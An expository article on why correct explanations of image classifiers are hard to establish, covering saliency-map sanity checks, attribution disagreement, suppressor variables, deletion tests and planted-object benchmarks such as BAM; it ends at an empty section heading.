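# Why correct explanations of deep networks are hard to establish, and what planted-object datasets can test

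## What is an explanation of a network's output, and what would make it correct?

To explain one output of a machine-learning model for a given input, a feature attribution method scores how much each feature of the input contributed to that output. In image recognition, the features are pixels or small regions, and researchers usually draw the scores as a picture, called a saliency map, in which high-scoring pixels are bright. A hospital might use such maps to check that a tumour classifier responds to the tumour and not to a mark left by the scanner.

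Testing an attribution method requires a correct explanation to compare its scores with. Nobody has such a reference explanation, usually called "ground truth", for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Since the late 2010s, researchers have made substitutes by planting objects in images and specifying in advance whether the network should rely on them.

### Classifiers and attribution methods

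An image classifier is a function that takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one number for each class. These class scores, or logits, can take any value, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The network computes the scores through layers of simple units with millions of adjustable weights. Training runs labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the score of the labelled class rises relative to the others. Because training rewards only correct labels and does not specify which pixels to use, the network can learn any regularity that separates the classes in the training images.

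Most attribution methods explain a single class score, such as the score for "tiger cat". One family uses derivatives. The plain gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image (often all black), which represents "feature absent", to the real image. It then multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images, so that the attributions add up to the change in the class score. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero wherever the calculation passes back through a rectifier unit. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each respond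 to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part.

The other family of methods changes the input and measures how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. LIME switches many random combinations of regions on and off and fits a linear model to the results; the model's coefficients are the attributions. Shapley-value methods such as KernelSHAP use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and give each region its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the regions could be added. All of these methods have to replace missing regions with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

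### Two maps of one photograph

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM and applied it and other explanation methods to a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation gave a sharp, detailed map for the class "tiger cat" and nearly the same map for "boxer", the dog's breed. Grad-CAM gave a blurred patch over the cat for "tiger cat" and over the dog for "boxer".

Almost anyone would prefer the Grad-CAM maps, which are clearly more useful for explaining one class rather than another. But viewers prefer them because they can see in the photograph where the cat is. That preference doesn't establish whether the network raised its score for "tiger cat" because of the stripes, the ears or something behind the animal. Selvaraju and colleagues had better evidence than appearance, because their maps resembled occlusion maps, which are made by covering parts of the image.

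In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading it can be to judge saliency maps by eye. They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and has no access to the network or its training data, and the two looked strikingly alike. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. The bird's shape remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, largely because both methods multiply by the input and so copy the structure of the photograph into the map. A map can therefore look like a sensible account of how a network recognised a bird even when the network's weights are random and it has learned nothing about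 birds. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test, which means that their maps depend on what the network learned. That dependence is necessary for a correct explanation but far from sufficient.

Explanation methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. The team also compared how pairs of methods ranked the pixels or regions of an image, using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings would give. LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90, but they ranked a modest number of regions rather than individual pixels, which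 alone could account for much of the difference.

Two methods can also disagree without either making an error. For example, if a model's score is 2*a* + *b* and the input is *a* = 1, *b* = 5, the gradient gives attributions of 2 and 1, which ranks *a* first. Gradient times input gives 2 and 5, which ranks *b* first. The gradient describes how sensitive the score is to each input, while the product describes how much of the present score each input supplies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore counts a disagreement as substantive only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and value sets of features in the same way. Methods that agree can also all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out.

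### Three things a correct explanation might match

We can call one map right and another wrong only if we say what a right map should match. There are at least three candidates, and much of the confusion in this field comes from switching between them.

An explanation of a network's output might describe any of three things. The first is the rule that generated the labels. If a photograph is labeled "jacamar" because it contains a jacamar, a tropical forest bird, then the label depends on the bird's pixels. The second is the evidence a person would cite, perhaps the bill and the plumage. These two often coincide, but in a medical dataset the label may come from a biopsy, while a radiologist would point to the ragged edge of a lump on the scan. The third is what this particular network used to compute this particular score, which might be the bill, the foliage, or both.

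The rule and the human evidence are the same for every network trained on the data, but what a network uses can change with its design and even with its random seed. A reference made before the network was trained therefore matches what the network used only if the network happened to learn the intended evidence.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) established terms for judging explanations of language models that have since spread to vision. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, which for a saliency map usually means that it marks what a person would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should not be tested by human judgement, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They also argue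 against testing it with reference answers supplied by people, because these record what the model should have done, and an explanation method should work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Scoring maps against masks and boxes

Even so, the most common reference for a saliency map is a region that a person drew, either a bounding box around the object or a mask that follows its outline. Researchers use two main scores. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's brightest point falls inside the region. Intersection over union keeps all pixels of the map above some threshold, then divides the area they share with the mask by the total area that they and the mask cover.

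Both scores measure plausibility but not faithfulness, since there is long-standing evidence that networks do not always recognise an object by the object itself. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that image classifiers could name the class from the background alone, and that they misclassified objects shown against the background of another class. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a more recent test on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background only sometimes matches the bird. The test blanked out the segments that a model had kept as foreground and left the rest. Accuracy stayed above 90% in two of the four groups of images and fell to between 30% and 35% in the other two. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so in those two groups the rest of the image was pushing the model towards the wrong answer. The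 same model averaged 84% with the foreground alone. It could therefore use either source, and we cannot tell from a correct label on an ordinary photograph which one it used.

A network might plausibly recognise the jacamar by the foliage. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists the jacamar among the classes whose surroundings are most informative about the label, although the experiment covered up the bird, and the outline of the cover may have affected the result. A faithful map of such a network would be bright on the leaves. Its peak would fall outside the box around the bird, so the pointing game would count it as a miss, and its overlap with the bird's mask would be close to zero. A map that marked whatever looked most like an animal would score well even though it would be wrong about what the network used.

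In practice it is hard to know when this has happened. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, tested a variant of Grad-CAM on brain scans with radiological masks. They measured how concentrated each map was inside the tumour, with a value of 1 expected by chance. The median was 4.20 for meningiomas, which have sharp edges, and 1.73 for gliomas of similar size, which spread into the surrounding tissue. They suggest that the classifier may have used swelling and displaced tissue outside the glioma mask, in which case the low score penalises a faithful map. They may be right, but the score would also be low if the maps were worse for gliomas, and the masks cannot distinguish the two cases.

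One remedy is to measure the network's reliance on the region separately. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, did this for three mammography classifiers. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or next to the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Jaheen then filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the score with the effect of filling in similar patches elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the gap may come from the classifiers rather than the maps. Such removal tests have difficulties of their own, but they directly measure how the network's output changes.

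Other papers skip this step. *CHiQPM* (2025) introduces a bird classifier and compares its Grad-CAM maps with those of a standard network. The classifier's maps place 83.4% of the activation on the bird, against 75.8% for the standard network. The paper calls this improved faithfulness because the bird "can be considered the region of the image responsible for the classification". This assumes that the networks relied on the bird, when the maps were supposed to show whether they did.

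Human masks can still be useful. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports that deleting regions people had marked as evidence had a much larger effect than deleting random regions of the same area, so people and networks often use the same parts of a picture. Plausibility is also a reasonable goal when the aim is to show people maps they can follow. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) builds its masks from points that survey participants marked, ranks attribution methods by their similarity to those masks, and explicitly states that it measures plausibility.

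### An annotated benchmark: Saliency-Bench

In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) assembled eight annotated image datasets and ran six attribution methods on them. People drew the reference regions for five of the datasets. For example, radiologists outlined lung nodules, and annotators marked the evidence for "man" or "woman" in photographs. For the other three, the team used the outline of the labelled object, such as a cat or a dog, in place of the region an annotator would have marked.

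The benchmark reports the two mask scores together with an insertion score meant to capture faithfulness. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds pixels from highest to lowest attribution, and records how quickly the class probability rises. Four of the methods scored as follows on one network, a ResNet-18 trained to tell men from women (higher is better in every column).

| Method | Overlap with mask | Pointing game | Insertion |
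|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients overlaps with the human masks more than twice as well as Grad-CAM, but it does worse on the other mask score and about half as well on insertion. The network may have used evidence outside the masks. Or the scores may depend on the texture of the map, since Grad-CAM inserts whole patches of the photograph and integrated gradients inserts scattered dots, which form an image unlike anything the network saw in training. The table doesn't show which of these reasons is right, and a user's choice of which method to trust would depend on the score they used.

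Researchers usually defend comparing attributions with a fixed reference by assuming that an accurate network must have learned the intended evidence. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls this the central assumption behind such comparisons in its online review of evaluation methods. The background experiments show that the assumption is weak for photographs, and a study from the same institute shows how much a plausibility score can change when it doesn't hold. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise pieces of clothing in images that also contained a misleading cue. In one version, the cue was a coloured square in the corner whose colour usually matched the label. They trained some of the networks with an additional penalty that pushed attributions towards the clothing. This raised the share of attribution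 inside the clothing mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the label by at most 1.6 points on average. The maps had therefore improved far more than the networks had. Training on images with everything but the clothing removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less. Without any such guidance, some networks relied on the square, and their maps marked it. Those maps did well when Dembinsky and colleagues tested them by altering pixels, but a comparison with the clothing mask would have counted them as failures.

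## Why is the correct explanation of a trained network so hard to establish?

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute its output for any image and follow each step of the calculation, yet this doesn't produce an agreed explanation of even one output. The weights fix the score for every possible image, but they don't determine how an attribution should divide one image's score among its features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements at once. The difficulty appears even in functions of two inputs, so it isn't caused by the network's size.

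### When either feature would be enough

Suppose a bird classifier's score is *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₁ is 1 if the bill is visible and *x*₂ is 1 if the plumage is visible. Each input is otherwise 0, which is also its baseline value. If a photograph shows both features, the score is 1. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, because the other is still there. An occlusion map would therefore give both features zero, although the score depends only on them. But adding either feature alone to the baseline raises the score from 0 to 1, which gives each of them full credit.

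Shapley values fall between these answers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the value for feature *i* as

φᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ_R [*v*(*S*_R ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*_R)]

where *M* is the number of features, *R* runs over all the orders in which they could be added, *S*_R is the set of features that come before *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. With two features there are two orders. Whichever feature comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half on average.

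One half each seems fair, but a classifier that needs both features gets the same answer. If we replace the maximum with the minimum, the score is 1 only when the bill and the plumage are both visible. The credit that each feature receives at (1, 1) is then:

| Score | Removing it from the image | Adding it to the baseline | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(*x*₁, *x*₂): either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
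| min(*x*₁, *x*₂): both are necessary | 1 | 0 | ½ |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The removal column shows whether the classifier would still recognise the bird with its bill hidden. Shapley values can't show this, because they are identical for the two classifiers.

Gradients give yet another answer. At (1, 1) the maximum has a kink, so it has no derivative. At (1.01, 1) the derivative is 1 for the bill and 0 for the plumage. Integrated gradients also gives the bill all the credit, because the bill's value stays larger along the whole line from the baseline. Shapley values divide the same total of 1.01 into 0.51 for the bill and 0.50 for the plumage. Such cases are probably common in photographs of objects, since most objects have several parts that would each be enough to identify them.

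### What counts as "absent"

We took 0 to mean "absent" because the inputs recorded whether a part was visible. Pixels have no such natural zero. Suppose an image has two pixels, white on the left (1) and black on the right (0), and a network's score is the left brightness minus the right, *x*₁ − *x*₂. The score is 1. For a linear function like this one, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline all assign each pixel its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline.

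With a black baseline, the white pixel gets 1 and the black pixel gets 0. A white baseline reverses these values, and a mid-grey baseline gives each pixel one half. The baseline image scores zero in all three cases, so the total to be explained stays the same, but changing the baseline from black to white moves all the credit from the white pixel to the black one. With a black baseline, these methods can't give black pixels any credit, even if the network relies on them to recognise something black, such as a crow.

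This also affects maps of real networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that attribution methods gave a bright watermark much less importance when small numbers stood for bright pixels and large numbers for dark ones, even though the picture is the same under either convention.

A common alternative is to define "absent" using the data. The interventional version replaces the missing feature with values drawn from other examples, regardless of the remaining features. The conditional version uses only values that are likely given the features that are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are never independent.

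Suppose a model's score is *x*₁, and a second feature, *x*₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0. Under the conditional definition, knowing that *x*₂ = 1 raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8, so the Shapley values become 0.6 and 0.4, and *x*₂ gets 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

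Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index still had a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with features that the model uses. Its interventional value was zero, but computing interventional values requires evaluating the model on combinations of features that could not occur in a real person.

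Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested each definition on a task that suited it. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's features to the average, starting with the features with the highest attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because interventional values measure what happens when a feature moves to its average. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional values recovered more of the 40. A sparse model uses one gene from a correlated group, often the wrong one, and conditional values spread the credit to its neighbours. Chen and colleagues call interventional values true to the model and conditional values true to the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition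 of the Shapley Value* (2023) objects that conditional values are true to both, and splits each one into a direct effect and an effect through other features. Under either view, a user has to decide what "absent" means before anyone can judge whether an attribution is right.

### A feature that helps without carrying information

The hardest case involves a feature that has nothing to do with the label. Suppose one sensor records a signal *y* plus a disturbance *d*, and another sensor records only the disturbance:

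*x*₁ = *y* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*

with *y* and *d* independent. The best predictor of *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers it exactly. The weight on *x*₂ is −1, as large as the weight on *x*₁, but *x*₂ on its own gives no information about *y* at all. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

Suppressors are probably common. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, mention a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age. They suggest that lighting or weather could be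 a suppressor in photographs.

If *y* = 1 and *d* = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 4 and −3, so the suppressor's score is three times the size of the output. If *y* and *d* are normal with equal variance and mean zero, the conditional Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, so the suppressor gets less credit but still some. These calculations don't settle whether crediting *x*₂ is a mistake.

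### The dispute over suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this standard, any credit for *x*₂ is a false positive. The condition is necessary but doesn't fully define importance, since it doesn't determine how much credit an associated feature should get.

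They then worked out what popular methods do on a slightly noisier version of the problem. The label *y* is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is *y* plus normal noise with standard deviation *s*₁; the other is pure noise with standard deviation *s*₂; and the two noises have correlation *c*. Scaled to unit length, the weights of the best linear classifier are

*w*₁ = α, *w*₂ = −α*cs*₁/*s*₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (*cs*₁/*s*₂)²)

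For the variances they plot, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 gives the informative feature a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor a weight of −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude, so a gradient would rank it first. Other methods rank the informative feature higher but still credit the suppressor. For example, setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that credit suppressors.

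In this example, a method called Pattern gives the suppressor *x*₂ an importance of exactly zero. Pattern replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, and the optimal classifier cancels the shared noise so well that its output has no correlation with *x*₂.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the argument to images and nonlinear networks. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. In another task, the shapes vary in position and rotation. In a third, called XOR, both shapes appear and the label depends on the combination of their signs, so neither shape alone predicts it. The benchmark has four tasks and three types of background, with 40,000 images for each combination.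 It compares 16 attribution methods on three network designs. The reference explanation is the set of pixels in the tetrominoes.

One background is smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The pixels just outside a shape are suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise inside the shape and subtract it. No attribution method did best in every case, and results for the same method varied with the network's design. An edge detector did better than nearly all of the methods when the shapes moved, and also in the XOR task with smoothed noise.

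That result counts against the attribution methods, but it also raises a question about the reference. An edge detector scores well because the shapes have sharp edges and the background doesn't. A map that correctly showed a network's use of background pixels would score lower for it. The benchmark doesn't measure how much each network relied on the background, so we can't tell how many of the false positives correctly marked pixels the network used.

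Clark and colleagues added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and varied how well it predicted the label. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the unequal set relied on it. Their area under the ROC curve (the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlated with the label. Networks trained on the equal set stayed close to 0.89.

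The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution fell on the watermark's area, while the watermark's link to the label in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. But the networks with no reason to use the watermark did not ignore it, which weakens that conclusion.

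A network trained without watermarks might still respond strongly to one, and a faithful map would then mark it. Comparing each map with how much the watermark changes that network's output would show whether the map is faithful.

Other researchers reject the requirement of a statistical link, at least as a general rule. Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that most users of attribution methods want to explain the model itself, so credit should go to the features the model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) also takes the model's behaviour as the reference, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. On this view *x*₂ deserves its credit because the model depends on it. If the noise probe breaks and reads zero, the output changes from *y* to *y* + *d*, and an engineer would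 want to know about that dependence.

Haufe and colleagues reply that in the real world the disturbance reaches both sensors. If *d* increases, *x*₁ and *x*₂ increase together and the output stays at *y*. They therefore question whether it makes sense to say that the model bases its decision on *x*₂ at all. In practice, they worry that people misread the credit given to a feature like *x*₂. A hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex might be exploiting a link between sex and the label, or it might be removing the influence of sex from another feature. The weight looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the data.

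The requirement also has a drawback that its supporters acknowledge. If two fair coins are tossed, each is scored as 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the scores, then neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Under a rule that considers one feature at a time, both coins would count as unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that such interactions make one-at-a-time measures insufficient.

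Their alternative uses knowledge of cause and effect. In their main example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The prior probability of diabetes is 15%. At a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 94% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, but less than 1% if the patient ate 110. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead calculate what would happen if someone set the glucose level from outside. This breaks its connection with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer gets any credit. The calculation requires a diagram of causes, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

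Both sides are partly right, because a correct explanation can mean one that identifies the features linked to the label or one that identifies the features the network used. What someone ate for breakfast doesn't indicate whether they have diabetes, but a good diagnostic model has to take it into account. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be correct in several senses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of every input the model uses. If the aim is to report what a network used, crediting a feature with no link to the label is not necessarily a false positive, because that feature can still change the output.

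Results from methods that remove credit from suppressors confirm this. Gjølbye and colleagues extended Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models and got fewer false positives than competing methods on the tetromino images. On a small problem with a suppressor, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave the suppressor substantial credit, while the new method gave it almost none, even though the best classifier for that problem uses it. The new method better identifies the features that carry the signal, but an engineer using it to check whether a model depends on a faulty sensor would miss that dependence if the sensor acted as a suppressor.

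### Deleting pixels

Because ordinary networks have no reference explanation, researchers often test attributions against the network itself. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns that without a reference, widely accepted measures are hard to find, and that benchmarks can become "advertisement space". The most popular substitute is the deletion test, also called pixel flipping. It removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records how quickly the class score or accuracy falls. A fast fall counts as evidence that the attribution map found the pixels that mattered.

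The test has the same problem of defining "absent", and it also produces images unlike anything in the training data. Adding a few thousand black dots to a photograph may lower the network's score because the dots cover the evidence, or because the network was not trained on images with such dots and responds to them unpredictably.

A small example shows how little training restricts that response. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, both 0 or both 1, and the label equals their shared value. The functions *x*₁ and *x*₁ + 7(*x*₂ − *x*₁) are both perfectly accurate on this data. Deleting *x*₂ from the input (1, 1) gives (1, 0), which never occurred in training. The first function's score stays at 1, and the second's falls to −6. The fall is a real property of the second function, but it depends on how that function behaves where there were no training examples. Nobody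 knows how much of the fall in a real network's score comes from such behavior, although researchers have measured how unreliable deletion tests are on a network built by hand.

Redundancy causes a different error. For the classifier that needs only the bill or the plumage, deleting the bill has no effect, so a map gains nothing at that step by ranking the bill first. Deleting a suppressor does reduce accuracy, so Haufe and colleagues object that deletion tests make methods look faithful for crediting features with no link to the label. That result is not a defect if we want to know what the model used. But they also point out that methods such as Shapley values work by removing features, so the test and the method can share a mistake. For example, an occlusion map made with grey patches will tend to do well in a test that deletes with grey patches, even if grey is a poor stand-in for an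 absent feature.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar images. It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Images with deleted pixels are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on them. If accuracy still falls, the deleted pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image could not replace.

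However, the new network is not the one that produced the map. Suppose the original network reads only *x*₁, one of the two features that always equal the label. The correct map credits only *x*₁. ROAR deletes *x*₁ and trains a new network, which learns to read the other feature, *x*₂, and is still perfectly accurate, so the correct map appears to have found nothing important. A false map that credited only *x*₂ would get the same result. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when pixels are removed from the dataset. That is useful to know about the data, but it can't identify which features the original network used, because equally accurate networks can use different features.

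Deletion can also add information. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing the pixels it highlights most strongly leaves a bird-shaped hole in the image. A retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, which would keep accuracy high regardless of what the removed pixels contained.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues avoid deletion by comparing a trained network's map with the map produced with random weights. But a map of random dots would also pass this check if the dots' positions depended on the weights, so the check can reject a method but can't confirm that one is correct.

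Even when a saliency method fails a sanity check, the failure may depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A random network still responds to the strokes, so its map may well show the digit. A trained network's map should show the digit too. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method works, so their similarity is weak evidence against it.

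They designed tasks in which the two answers should differ, and compared the plain gradient, which had passed the original check, with guided backpropagation, which had failed it. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify images as complete or incomplete. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both of these networks reached 99% accuracy. Both methods produced maps that marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and these maps looked different from those of a random network.

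They also built a task from photographs. Each image contained two small pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboons. The label was always the class of the picture from the espresso group. A trained network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both methods gave positive scores only to the picture that determined the label. A random network's maps covered both pictures.

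Guided backpropagation therefore passes the check on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the check may be too weak to separate existing methods. Their evidence shows that a result from one set of images may not hold for another. But it is mainly example maps from two methods, compared by eye, so it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. The original finding also still stands, because a method that fails on ordinary photographs may still mislead people who use it on them.

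Unlike the original check, their tasks also came with an expectation, fixed in advance, of where a correct map should be bright. Yona and Greenfeld say they know the correct maps because a network can reach high accuracy only by attending to one type of object and ignoring the other. The network does have to attend to the first type, since the label depends on nothing else. They assume that it must also ignore the other type, but a network can be accurate and still respond to an object that has no bearing on the label.

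## How does pasting objects into scenes produce a reference explanation?

An experimenter who builds the images can choose which objects are relevant to the label, but must still measure what a network trained on those images responds to. Researchers at Google Brain did both, using captions on photographs in 2018 and objects pasted into scenes in 2019.

### Captions on photographs

The captions were a test of TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which scores a whole concept, such as stripes, instead of individual pixels. In *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), the user supplies some images that show the concept and some random ones. Both sets go through the network, and a linear classifier learns to separate them using the values they produce in one of the network's layers. The direction that separates the two sets is the concept activation vector. To score stripes for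 the class "zebra", the 2017 version shifts the layer's values for each zebra photograph along this direction and counts how often the probability of "zebra" rises. If it rises for 80 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8. A later version uses the derivative of the class score along the same direction. Both versions give one number for a whole class, so TCAV produces no saliency map and can't explain a single image.

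*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) compared TCAV with a known answer by training four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each training set had a different share of wrong captions. A network trained on only correct captions could learn to recognise the word and ignore the rest of the picture, while one trained on many wrong captions had to rely on the rest of the picture.

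The team couldn't tell from the training set alone which of these a network had learned, so they measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. Kim's slides, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, equate this accuracy with the importance of the image concept, and the TCAV scores followed it closely. But the accuracy is only an approximate reference. Like the bird classifier that needs only the bill or the plumage, a network that could use either the caption or the picture would stay accurate without captions, however much it relied on them when they were present.

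The team also tested whether saliency maps would lead people to the same answer. Fifty workers from an online marketplace looked at two types of map for each of the three classes, all from one network, and judged whether the image or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the cases they reached no significant consensus, and Kim notes that they were very confident even when they were wrong.

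This result could mean that the maps were wrong or that the workers misread correct ones. Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim wanted to test the maps without relying on people to interpret them, and to use images closer to ordinary photographs.

### Ten objects in ten scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces a dataset called BAM, for "benchmarking attribution methods". Yang and Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and pasted them into scene photographs from MiniPlaces. The dataset has ten classes of object, including backpack, bird and dog, and ten classes of scene, including bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. Each object measures between a third and a half of the scene image and sits at a random position. Before pasting, Yang and Kim removed any scene that already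 contained an object from one of the ten classes, so every dog in the finished dataset, for example, was pasted in.

Every object class appears in every scene class, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairs, or 100,000 images in all. Each image has an object label and a scene label, so a picture of a dog in a bedroom is labeled both "dog" and "bedroom". The object's outline is known, and it determines exactly which pixels belong to the object.

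The equal numbers make the object irrelevant to the scene label. Of the 10,000 images that contain a dog, 1,000 show a bedroom. Someone who sees only the dog should give "bedroom" a probability of 10%, the same as for an image they haven't seen. The scene is irrelevant to the object label for the same reason.

Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images for both. Each network was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. They started from weights trained on ImageNet, and training then adjusted all the layers. The page for the *BAM* code on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists 90,000 training images and 10,000 validation images.

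### Relative importance

A correct map of the scene network would not necessarily give the object a score of zero. The paper's first version, *BIM* (Yang and Kim, 2019), from July of that year, came close to claiming that it would. It called an object that appears in every class unimportant and described the networks as having "known ground truth".

In the November revision, Yang and Kim claim to control only the relative importance of features, meaning that a feature matters more in one situation than in another. They make two such comparisons and say that they do not know any feature's absolute importance.

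The first comparison is between the two networks. When both are given the same picture of a dog in a bedroom, the dog should affect the output of the network that classifies objects more than the output of the network that classifies scenes. A correct attribution method should therefore give the dog a higher score when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network.

The second comparison uses only the scene network and two versions of one picture, one with a dog covering part of the bedroom and one without the dog. Yang and Kim expect the dog to matter less to the network than the scenery it covers, as a grey square would if someone pasted the same square onto every training image, whatever the class. A method that scores the dog above that scenery has therefore produced a false positive. Yang and Kim chose dogs over grey squares because a map that highlights a recognisable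 animal is more likely to mislead a reader.

These expectations give only the direction of a difference, not its size, and they allow the scene network to respond somewhat to the dog. An attribution of 0.1 for the dog could therefore be right or wrong. But if the scene network depends more on the scenery, a method that gives the dog 0.6 and the scenery under it 0.3 has the order wrong, whatever the true values are.

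### Checking what the networks depend on

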